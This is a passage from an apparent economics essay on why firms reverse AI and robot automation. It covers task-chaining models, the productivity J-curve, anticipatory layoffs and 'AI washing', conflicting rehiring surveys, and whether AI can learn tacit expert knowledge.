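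The numbers mostly support GM. If each of the 50 robots did one person's job on each of two shifts, they would replace 100 people, less than a tenth of those out of work. But Cotton complained only that GM could have recalled some of its workers, which is compatible with GM's account. If sales recover, GM will need fewer people than before because of the robots, so some of the temporary layoffs could become permanent.

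Factory Zero is weaker evidence of a pause than Kamigo. Hamtramck never got rid of its robots, and 50 arms on one kind of task are a modest addition to a plant that opened with 260. The guided vehicles have also come back to an easier job than the one GM first bought them for. GM once hoped they would replace the assembly line, but now describes them as delivering materials.

### Chains of steps

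*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton and three other economists, offers a reason why a firm might be right to avoid AI for years and then use it for many tasks at once. The paper models production as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can check the result, or AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last step.

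If the check takes time $t$, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, then a chain of three steps takes an expected

$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 q_3}$

of the worker's time. The worker checks the result and, if it is wrong, has the AI start again. A chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average.

Suppose a clerk at an insurer reads a claim, looks up the policy and drafts a reply. Each step takes 10 minutes by hand, 30 in total, and checking the AI's work takes 15.

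| AI's success rate per step | Chance that all three succeed | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 44 minutes |
| 79.4% | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 85% | 61% | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 86% | 17.5 minutes |

An insurer that gave up on AI when it was 70% accurate and came back when it was 95% accurate would have been right both times, because the clerk should do the work by hand at the lower accuracy and the AI should do it at the higher one.

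Below the threshold, AI could improve from 50% to 79% per step without saving this insurer's clerk any time. Just above it, each further percentage point saves more than a minute per claim, but by 95% each point saves only about half a minute. The insurer goes straight from using no AI to using it for all three steps, because checking any single step would take longer than doing it.

The formula favors the AI by assuming that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, when an AI that has misread a claim once may well misread it again. If the clerk instead does the whole job by hand after one failed attempt, the expected times at 70% and 95% become 35 and 19 minutes. The break-even point is still a 50% chance that all three steps succeed.

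AI doesn't have to be good at every step, either. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step faster. Yet the fastest arrangement is to have AI do all three in a chain, which takes 15.6 units of time. Giving each step to whichever does it faster would take 35.4. The chain is faster because the check at the end is quick and because the firm avoids doing the first step separately, which would be slow however it was done. This complicates the first explanation, because a firm may automate a step that depends on tacit knowledge long before AI can do it reliably, provided that someone can tell quickly whether the final result is right.

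### Why would a firm retreat?

In this model, better AI never causes a firm to reverse automation. The economists prove, for a block of three neighbouring steps with fixed costs, that if AI does a step at one level of reliability, it also does that step at any higher level. A reversal therefore requires either a mistake or a change in costs.

The insurer might have tested the AI on simple claims, where it got each step right 85% of the time, but found that this fell to 70% on the full range. The expected time per claim would then rise from 24 minutes to 44. Or the insurer might have assumed that a check takes 15 minutes when it takes 25, in which case an AI that gets each step right 85% of the time needs 41 minutes per claim. The manual work might also get faster, as it did with Toyota's jigs. If the clerk learns to handle a claim in 15 minutes, even a perfect AI would take just as long,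 because checking its work still takes 15 minutes.

A firm that says the technology came too early may therefore mean that its managers misjudged how good it was. Waiting for a better model helps if the AI is unreliable, but it won't help a firm that doesn't know how to run a fair trial.

The model also assumes that the person checking always notices a failure. Suppose the clerk misses one failure in ten, and the AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time. The expected time per claim falls from 29 minutes to 27 because the clerk sends fewer drafts back, but about 9% of the replies that go out are wrong. A manager who looked only at the times would think the AI had improved. As in the second explanation, a firm could keep the automation long after it should have reversed it.

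### Evidence for the chaining model

The economists tested the model on two sets of data. The first was a US government database of roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, which they combined with ratings of what AI could do and records of what people had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. The database doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the economists had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order them. The second was a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order.

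In both the occupations and the business processes, the tasks that people gave to AI tended to sit next to each other. The average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than when the economists shuffled the tasks at random. In the occupations, AI was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it did the one right before or after, even in comparisons of similar tasks. In the business processes, people used AI less where the steps it could do were scattered. The occupations showed no clear effect of scattering, perhaps because the order of their tasks was a language model's guess.

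*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* presents these results as associations, not proof that chaining causes the pattern. An average run of 1.45 tasks is also barely a chain, since most runs must have been a single task. The bigger gap in the evidence on reversals is that the economists tested where people use AI at one stage of its development and didn't follow any firm as the technology improved. The thresholds, which would make both a retreat and a return sensible, are therefore still a prediction.

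### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a pattern resembling flat returns followed by a jump. A firm that adopts a technology such as computers also has to train people, write new procedures and reorganise its work. National statistics include the cost of all this but mostly leave out its value as an investment, so productivity seems to fall. Later the firm benefits from the investment, and productivity looks better than it is. When the economists corrected US figures for such investments related to computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

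Electric power is the standard historical example. Many American factories first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big gains came in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the floor to suit the work.

The J-curve includes an early loss that the chaining model lacks. In the chaining model, a firm loses nothing while AI is too weak, because it doesn't use it. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that manufacturers that adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first and gain later, so the dip isn't merely a flaw in the statistics.

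Suppose a firm spends $2 million over two years preparing for a new tool, which then saves it $1 million a year. The firm breaks even four years after the project starts. If it cancels the project after two years, it has spent the full $2 million and saved nothing. Some reversals may be mistakes of this kind.

A $2 million loss after two years doesn't show whether a tool needs more time or will never work. A better sign is whether people have to correct the tool less often over time. A shift supervisor said Starbucks' stock-counting tool was getting less accurate, so more time would probably not have fixed it.

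### Keeping the option to wait

A firm that doesn't know how good a machine will become can wait before deciding whether to buy it. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why it often should, even if it expects the investment to be profitable. Waiting is valuable when the firm can't get its money back and will know more later.

Suppose a bot costs $1 million to install, and the firm can't recover any of it. The total savings are equally likely to be $2 million or $400,000, and the firm will know which in a year, when the next version comes out. If it installs the bot now, it can expect to gain $200,000. If it waits, and installs the bot only if the savings will be $2 million, it can expect to gain $500,000. Waiting is better even if the delay costs the firm $100,000.

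Dismissing experienced staff is also hard to undo. If a bot has a 40% chance of failing, and rebuilding the team would cost $1 million, keeping the team during the trial is worth up to $400,000. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its 45 cuts within weeks because the people were still there, while Ford took three years to add its 350 specialists.

Waiting has disadvantages that this calculation leaves out. A firm can learn some things only by using a machine, and a competitor may learn them first. A firm that waits also has to keep trying new versions, or it won't notice when one is good enough.

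The same theory raises a problem for the idea that reversals are pauses. A firm that takes out a machine and later puts it back pays for the change twice. A firm that expects a much better version in six months should usually keep the bad one until then. Managers who remove a machine anyway presumably expect a long wait, or can't tolerate the damage in the meantime. This applies more to a line of robots than to a chatbot, which a firm can switch off and on again fairly cheaply.

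### How long reversals last

The insurer in the example should return to AI when the error rate per step falls from 30% to just under 21%. If the error rate halves every year, that takes between six and seven months. If it falls by only 5% a year, it takes seven years. The wait is much longer for jobs with more steps. With ten steps instead of three, but the same 30 minutes of manual work and 15-minute check, the error rate per step has to fall below 7%. Starting from 30%, that takes just over two years if the rate halves every year, and 29 years if it falls by 5% a year.

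These rates are invented, but software plausibly improves at a rate closer to the first and factory equipment at a rate closer to the second. Reversals may therefore be much shorter in customer service than in car plants.

Some reversals in car plants have lasted decades. Krzywdzinski (2020) reports in *Automation, digitalization, and changes in occupational structures in the automobile industry* that American car makers, above all GM, lost faith in high-tech automation at the end of the 1980s. The success of lean production had a similar effect in the 1990s in Europe, where Volkswagen and Fiat had been enthusiastic about automation. Robots became common in welding and painting, but three decades after GM's retreat, final assembly was still much less automated than either. Krzywdzinski criticises economists for assuming that automation increases steadily.

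The contrast between machining and assembly is older still. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens describes a cylinder-block line that Ford opened in Cleveland in 1951. It was nearly 400 metres long and carried out hundreds of operations, with one supervisor and two maintenance workers. People at Kamigo were still fitting pistons to rods 73 years later, so if assembly technology was only premature, it has remained so for a very long time.

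Supporters of this explanation may be right that robots are only now becoming good enough, and that GM's new robot arms at Factory Zero are the start of a return to automation. But one can say "not yet" about any failure, so supporters need to specify when the firm should automate again, or at least how reliable the robots must be first. The work also changes during a long pause. Cars now come with more variants and options than they did in the 1980s, and Krzywdzinski points out that variety makes assembly harder to automate. So a robot that could have built the cars of 1985 might not be able to build today's.

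The more recent cases are less than a decade old, and several don't look like pauses in automation. Klarna never switched its bot off. Better fuselage robots at Boeing would now have to outperform both the flex-track system and the old manual method. Tesla called its return to manual work temporary, but no future robot will place the fibreglass mats, because Tesla removed them from the car.

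## Explanation five: many of the jobs were never automated

Many of the firms that blamed AI for layoffs in 2025 and 2026 may never have automated the jobs they cut. They may have cut them because money was tight, or because they expected AI to do the work later. The other four explanations don't cover these cases, because they all assume that a machine took over some work and then fell short. If a firm hires again for work it never automated, that is poor evidence about whether AI can do the work.

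### Cuts made in advance

Thomas Davenport, a professor who studies how companies use technology, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use.

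Davenport and Srinivasan say that reductions made in anticipation of AI are thirty times the number that followed from using it, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. They seem to have divided 60% by 2%, which compares anticipatory cuts of every size with only the large cuts that followed from use. Counting only large cuts on both sides gives a ratio of about ten to one. That is still lopsided, but the survey is a year old. AI agents can do much more now than in December 2025, so the share of cuts that follow from real use has probably risen.

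Most of the executives found AI useful. Human Resources Director reports that 45% of organisations were getting a great deal of value from it and another 45% a moderate amount. A tool can save everyone in an office an hour a day without doing anyone's whole job.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue to see whether job cuts went together with returns. Among companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). Companies with high returns had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, described the cuts as mostly small and a "one-time exercise".

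Gartner's finding is better evidence that job cuts don't produce returns than that no machine did the work. If AI had been doing the work of the people who left, the companies where it worked best would probably have cut the most jobs. But a company with high returns might grow and need all its staff, while one with poor returns might cut jobs to recover what it spent on AI.

### Why cut before the machine works?

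Cutting a job before AI can do it looks like a mistake. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year, does work worth $80,000, and will be replaceable by AI in a year. A firm that dismisses the employee now loses $20,000 by not waiting. Cutting early makes sense only if the work is worth less than it costs, and in that case the firm seems to have enough reason to cut the job without AI.

Firms often keep people through a bad year because hiring again is expensive, a practice economists call labour hoarding. Suppose that in a slump an employee's work is worth $10,000 less than their pay, and that finding and training a replacement next year would cost $20,000. The firm saves money by keeping the employee. Now suppose the managers think there is a 60% chance that AI will do the job by next year. The expected cost of hiring again falls to $8,000, so the firm lays the employee off. If the managers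 have judged the odds correctly, four such firms in ten will be hiring again a year later.

The slump and AI both caused this cut, so the firm could blame either in a press release and be partly right. When the firm hires again, its managers have learned that AI arrived later than they hoped, but not which part of the job was difficult.

Starbucks made this kind of bet when it cut labour in its stores, hoping equipment would make up for it. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor at the University of Guelph, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that this is probably one of the first times companies have cut jobs before the savings existed. She blames optimistic forecasts by technology companies and vendors who promised production increases of 20% to 30%.

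Managers may also have little choice about cutting jobs. A Gartner analyst told Computerworld that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), an anonymous blog post. A manager can meet such a target by cutting jobs, whether or not the AI works.

### "AI washing"

A firm can also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI and then attribute the cuts to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" of this sort and some real displacement, but that he didn't know the proportions.

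In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints (New Jersey Business & Industry Association, *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*). AI could still have been one of several real reasons, so 59% is too high an estimate of the share of layoffs that had nothing to do with it.

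A 2026 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, had a similar result. In it, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring, according to HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Nearly 69% of human resources leaders said their organisations were using AI to support or justify changes. Restructuring is a vague category, though, and a company that reorganises a department around a chatbot could reasonably choose it.

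In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell report that when Gallup asked Americans who were unemployed because of a layoff to give, in their own words, the main reason they were laid off, 1% mentioned AI or automation. They point out that many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and that an employer may have had AI in mind without telling the worker.

It is less clear that the story persuades investors. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US companies. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) reports that the average share-price reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, although a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, saw their shares jump. This doesn't quite refute the managers in the Resume.org survey,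 because shares might have fallen if the same companies had said sales were weak.

Ma also found companies that laid people off to free up money before investing heavily in AI. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta have both explained cuts this way. AI does cause such layoffs, but only because it is expensive, and saving for a new headquarters would give a firm the same reason to cut jobs.

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Hong reports that US employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. The count relies on employers' own explanations and includes cuts made to fund AI spending as well as cuts that AI made possible. It leaves out unannounced reductions by employers that used AI to shrink by not replacing people who left.

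### What rehiring can say about the tasks

Even a precise rehiring rate would provide little evidence about AI if firms made most of the cuts in anticipation of it. By the ratio in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, of 100 firms that made large cuts and blamed AI, about 91 cut in anticipation and nine cut because AI was doing the work.

Suppose a third of the 91 hire again, and AI fails at one in ten of the nine. About 31% of all the firms then hire again. If instead a quarter of the 91 hire again and AI fails at all nine, the total is about 32%. So we can't tell from an overall rehiring rate of about a third whether AI failed at a tenth of the firms that used it or at all of them.

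Individual cases are more informative, because one can check whether the automated system was in use. Klarna's chatbot and Starbucks' stock counter were both widely used, so the fifth explanation doesn't fit those cases well. It fits the many job cuts about which outsiders know only that the firm mentioned AI in a press release.

### Cheaper staff or dearer staff?

If firms wanted a smaller wage bill all along, we would expect them to refill the jobs with lower-paid workers. According to TechSpot, Forrester predicted in late 2025 that most firms would do this by moving the jobs offshore.

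Gartner, by contrast, expects that rehiring will probably cost more. It forecasts that by 2029 firms will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*).

The only relevant records come from Visier, which sells software for analysing personnel data. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* reports that people rehired by an employer that had laid them off got a 5% pay increase, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. High performers were more than twice as likely to be rehired as others, so part of the difference may be an ordinary reward for good work.

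Visier's data can't refute Forrester's claim that the jobs are coming back offshore or at lower pay, because they cover only people who return to the same employer. If a bank dismisses an analyst in Chicago and hires another in Bangalore, the data don't count the new hire as a return. Returning individuals may well cost more while refilled jobs cost less on average. But for now Forrester's claim is mostly a forecast, supported by a few cases. Klarna's plan to replace outside contractors with its own freelancers is about the closest well-known example, but nobody has published the saving.

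### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In Amazon's shops without checkouts, the machine did some of the work, but people did more of it than customers realised. Amazon opened its first Go shop to the public in Seattle in 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors tracked what each customer took, and Amazon charged the customer afterwards. The company called the system Just Walk Out and later installed it in some of its larger Fresh supermarkets.

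The technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50. It also reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Many people who repeated the report changed it to say that Indian workers watched shoppers live and acted as remote cashiers.

Amazon rejected that account. In April 2024 Dilip Kumar, the executive responsible for the technology, wrote that algorithms produced the receipts and that nobody watched live video to do it. According to Amazon, the workers mainly labelled images to train the system, and checked a small minority of visits when it couldn't identify what someone had bought.

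People who label old footage of shoppers are helping to build the machine, and Amazon will need fewer of them as it improves. But a reviewer who watches video to settle a doubtful receipt is doing part of a cashier's job from another continent. To tell how much the stores relied on this second kind of work, we would need to know how many receipts would have been wrong on a day without reviewers, and Amazon hasn't published that number.

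In 2024 Amazon removed its Just Walk Out system from its US Fresh supermarkets and offered Dash Carts instead, trolleys that scan the goods and show a running total. It said that customers on bigger shopping trips wanted to see what they were spending and saving. Customers and the carts took over the checkout work, and little of it went back to cashiers. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops and turn some of them into branches of Whole Foods, the supermarket chain it owns. It still sells Just Walk Out to other businesses, such as stadiums and airports, where people buy a few things in a hurry. The closures are therefore weak evidence that the technology failed, since they include Fresh supermarkets that had already stopped using it.

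### Surveys of rehiring and regret

How often do firms reverse? The published figures range from 5% to 68%:

| Source | Who or what it covers | Result | Share of what? | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, 2025 | Senior business leaders | 55% called the cuts a mistake | Leaders who had cut jobs because of AI | Workforce planning software |
| Orgvue, 2026 | Organisations | 32% rehired staff | Those that cut jobs expecting savings from AI | Workforce planning software |
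| Robert Half, 2026 | US hiring managers | 32% restored the same or similar roles | Those whose organisations cut jobs because of AI | Staffing |
| Careerminds | Organisations | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Those that made AI-led layoffs | Help for laid-off workers |
| SHL, 2026 | US workers | 19% were replaced by AI and asked back | Disputed | Tests of employees' skills |
| Visier | Personnel records | 5.3% rehired | People laid off for any reason | Personnel data software |

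Orgvue's 2025 figure measures regret, and a leader can regret a cut without reversing it. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 39% of the leaders Orgvue surveyed had made cuts because of AI, and that 55% of those, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, thought it had been the wrong decision. Stan attributes to Forrester a finding that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. This may well be the Orgvue figure, repeated without saying that it covers only leaders who had made cuts.

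Robert Half has described its own result in two incompatible ways. *The AI hiring paradox* states that three in ten employers cut positions after introducing AI and later restored them, while *Navigating the AI era* states that three in ten of those who cut positions have restored them. If 39% of employers had made cuts, as in Orgvue's sample, the first version would mean that 77% of those employers restored positions. The second would mean that 30% of them did, or 12% of all employers.

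The smaller number is more likely to be right. Hong reports the later figure of 32% as a share of employers that made cuts, and Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* does the same with the 34% from a Canadian version of the survey. TechSpot reports the result as a share of all companies surveyed and gives 44% for finance. If that were right, at least 44% of all finance employers would have cut jobs because of AI and then restored them within a few years.

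The Canadian managers also gave their reasons. 38% cited a need for more human oversight than expected, 38% cited an increase in business, and 33% cited overwork among the remaining staff, the least common of the eight reasons. The percentages add up to 289, so the average manager chose nearly three. The answers support unwritten work (the job needed institutional knowledge), an unready organisation (teams didn't use the tools consistently) and several other explanations, but the percentages are too close together to rank them. The managers who needed more people because business was growing may not have been correcting a mistake.

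The Careerminds survey found far more rehiring than the others. Tilo reports that, among its organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Orgvue asked about much the same kind of organisation and found that only 32% had rehired anyone. Different definitions might explain part of the gap, but it is wide enough to suggest that the surveys reached very different firms.

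These numbers measure different things, so it would be wrong to average them even if every answer were accurate. Suppose one company cuts 1,000 jobs and restores none, while two small firms each cut ten and restore five. Two thirds of the firms have rehired, and the average firm has restored a third of the jobs it cut, but only ten of the 1,020 jobs, about 1%, have come back.

### SHL's 19%

SHL's figure has caused the most confusion. The version given earlier, nearly 20% of replaced US workers, comes from the headline of Hong's article. In the article itself, 19.1% of all American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them to return. Canadian HR Reporter defines "AI rebounding" as actually going back to the same job, which not everyone who is asked to return does.

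About 160 million Americans have jobs. If SHL's 19.1% applied to all of them, about 31 million people would have been replaced and asked back. By Challenger's count, employers cited AI for only about 176,000 announced job cuts from January 2025 to October 2026, so SHL's figure would be more than 170 times too large.

Challenger misses many layoffs, so a comparison with government data is fairer. James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges for all reasons in March 2026. At that rate, there would have been about 82 million between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, when SHL began its survey. More than a third would have to be cases where AI replaced a worker and the employer then wanted that worker back. Gallup's 1%, applied to the same monthly figure, gives 19,000 AI layoffs a month, which is at least roughly comparable to Challenger's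 12,000.

So 19.1% can't be a realistic share of all workers. SmarterArticles gives the American sample as 1,029 people, so the usual margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the result. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, and others may have clicked "yes" without reading carefully. In a Pew Research Center survey of an opt-in online panel, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. SHL's rate was also higher among younger workers, at 24%.

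If the headline were right instead, and 19.1% of replaced workers had been asked back, Challenger's count would imply about 34,000 people. The two interpretations differ by a factor of 900. The smaller number, 34,000, is believable, but the survey as Hong's text describes it doesn't support that figure, which would require knowing how many respondents AI had replaced.

### Visier's personnel records

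A major advantage of Visier's figure is that it comes from employee records rather than people's memories or guesses about motive. The company examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations and found that about 5.3% of those laid off returned to the same employer. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* adds that the data run from 2018 to 2024 and that Visier counted people who returned within 15 months.

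Most of those layoffs therefore had nothing to do with AI, and the data end before employers began to cite AI often as a reason for layoffs. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen. Visier's researcher, Andrea Derler, was less certain than the headline suggests and said it was hard to tell why.

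The figure is most useful as a baseline, because it shows how much rehiring happens anyway. If each laid-off person has a 5.3% chance of returning, the chance that a firm rehires at least one of $n$ people is

$1 - 0.947^n$

For seven people, this is 32%, the same as the share of firms that rehired in Orgvue's 2026 survey. For 20 people, it is 66%. Rehiring tends to cluster in particular firms, which would lower these percentages, but managers in the surveys could also count new people in similar roles, which would raise them. Either way, a firm that lays off a few dozen people and later takes some back is behaving much as firms did before anyone blamed AI, so surveys in which a third of firms have rehired someone are hardly evidence of a new trend.

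### Forecasts are not counts

Several of the most quoted numbers are forecasts. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Its forecast of 30% by 2029 refers to the share of laid-off employees who would be rehired. Both forecasts could hold if every company had cut the same number of people and the half that rehired took back 60% of theirs.

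Forrester predicts that half of the layoffs will be reversed, which is a bolder claim than Gartner's prediction about half of companies. All three predictions come from firms that sell advice on such decisions, and Gartner published its forecast for 2029 along with a new framework for workforce planning. The predictions could still be right, but none of them should be counted as evidence that reversals are common.

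Gartner published a count alongside its February forecast, but it got much less attention. In October 2025, only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Most had kept the same number while serving more customers. If half of that 20% eventually rehire, one in ten of these organisations will have reversed their cuts.

### Measuring the real rate

Some biases make reversals look more common than they are. The surveys' sponsors mostly sell services to firms that need to hire or are worried about cutting the wrong people. The surveys also count hiring due to growth, normal turnover or the end of a slump as a reversal if the original cut was attributed to AI.

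Other biases hide reversals. Firms have reasons to keep quiet about them, and returned work is hard to trace when it comes back under a new job title or goes to an overseas contractor. Personnel records would also miss cases like Starbucks' stock counter, where the firm had nobody to rehire. Many of the 2026 cuts are only months old, and people in Visier's data took just under six months on average to return, so many reversals may still be coming.

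A researcher with access to companies' records could get a much better figure by collecting four things:

- the tasks in each job before the cut, and the reason the firm gave internally
- the machine's own logs, to see what share of those tasks it was doing when the people left
- payroll and contractor spending for the next two or three years, including overseas
- the same information for similar jobs that the firm cut for other reasons.

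The logs would distinguish jobs that were automated from jobs that were cut in anticipation of automation. Comparing AI cuts with other cuts would control for the ordinary rehiring that Visier found. If 9% of people cut for AI came back and 5% of people cut for other reasons did, AI would account for at most four percentage points. Contractor spending would help identify jobs that came back as contract work.

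Governments collect little data on whether machines took over the work of laid-off employees or whether the jobs later returned. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers to indicate on mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason, but their answers don't establish whether a machine was doing the work. Employers also don't have to report when the jobs come back.

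## Whether AI can learn unwritten work

If a later machine can learn what a firm's veterans knew, a reversal caused by unwritten work is temporary. The first and fourth explanations therefore disagree mainly about how much of this knowledge AI can learn without anyone explaining it.

The tacit knowledge Polanyi described is less of an obstacle for a system that learns from examples than for a programmer. Suppose the best agents at a help desk ask one more question before suggesting a fix, but only when the customer's description is vague, and none of them has noticed doing it. In the chat records, agents who ask the question solve 85% of these cases, and agents who suggest a fix straight away solve 70%. If engineers train a model to favour the replies in successful chats, it will start asking the question without anyone having to state the rule.

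To learn unwritten work from records, an AI model needs records of what the expert noticed, what the expert did and how it turned out. For example, a mechanic might replace a bearing when she hears a certain rattle. If her job sheets list only the mileage and the new part, a model can learn how often she replaces bearings at each mileage. More of these job sheets wouldn't teach it about the rattle, but adding sound recordings might.

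*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tests this directly by comparing what experts said about their own work with what language models extracted from the experts' conversations. The models' version led to better replies and taught novices more, although a handful of conversations wasn't enough. Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell held for these experts, but their conversations contained some of what they couldn't explain.

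*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge can't be written down at any length. If so, better interviews and thicker manuals will never capture it. A model could still learn it, because a model doesn't need a written version.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins began in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective.

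Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what another person needs to know. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was of this kind, and so are most of the hotel doorman's duties. This knowledge may be missing from a firm's data because nobody thought to record it, but the firm can often get it by asking.

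Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Collins thinks people could use the physics of cycling as they ride if they could calculate fast enough. Written records contain almost nothing of such skills, so a machine needs cameras, sensors or practice. Practice in simulation is becoming more useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the AI model of that name, reports a score of 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% with the previous version. But real bolts and floppy mats vary in ways that a simulation may leave out.

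Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how imperfect a loaf may be before it is unacceptable, because that depends on what people expect of bread. Collins says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind to explain, but a machine may be able to learn it because communities leave a huge number of traces of it in reviews, complaints and letters. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of asking a language model to write an email denying an employee a raise. The model will probably use a professional and conciliatory tone, although no programmer has defined what that means. So collective knowledge may be easier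 for AI to learn than bodily skills that physicists can already explain.

The traces do go out of date. If a bakery's customers prefer a darker crust this year, a model trained on last year's reviews will misjudge their taste until someone updates it. The three kinds also usually occur together, as Collins stresses. A mechanic who repairs a gearbox works partly by feel, knows which supplier's parts to avoid, and judges how much noise the customer will put up with. AI could learn one of these and still be unable to do the job.

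### A tool that learned from the best agents

The best field evidence that AI can pass on unstated skills comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

The company gave some of the agents a tool based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developers had trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. It suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

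Only two people were available to train the agents, so members of the same team got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the economists compare each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

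With the tool, agents resolved 15% more chats per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. New agents who had the tool were resolving 2.5 chats an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled agents showed no significant increase, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

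This pattern suggests that the tool was spreading the best agents' habits. If it had only saved typing, the best agents' chats should have become shorter too, and they didn't. The messages of less skilled agents also became more like those of skilled ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Those agents had probably learned from the suggestions. But breakdowns were rare, and the economists could measure only how long those chats took, not whether the agents solved the problem.

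The study doesn't show that the tool could have replaced the agents. Agents adopted only 38% of its suggestions on average, and it made none when it had too little data on a topic. The tool used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gain is out of date. The finding that examples can transmit a skill nobody has spelled out is less likely to be outdated.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where customers gave higher ratings to agents who had AI help. It too found signs that the AI could disrupt the work of the best agents.

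### An AI that interviews job applicants

Interviewing seems to need a feel for people, and the recruiters at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, expected an AI voice agent to do it worse than they did. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this on applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 of 70,884 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. A human recruiter always assessed the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

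Applicants interviewed by AI got an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

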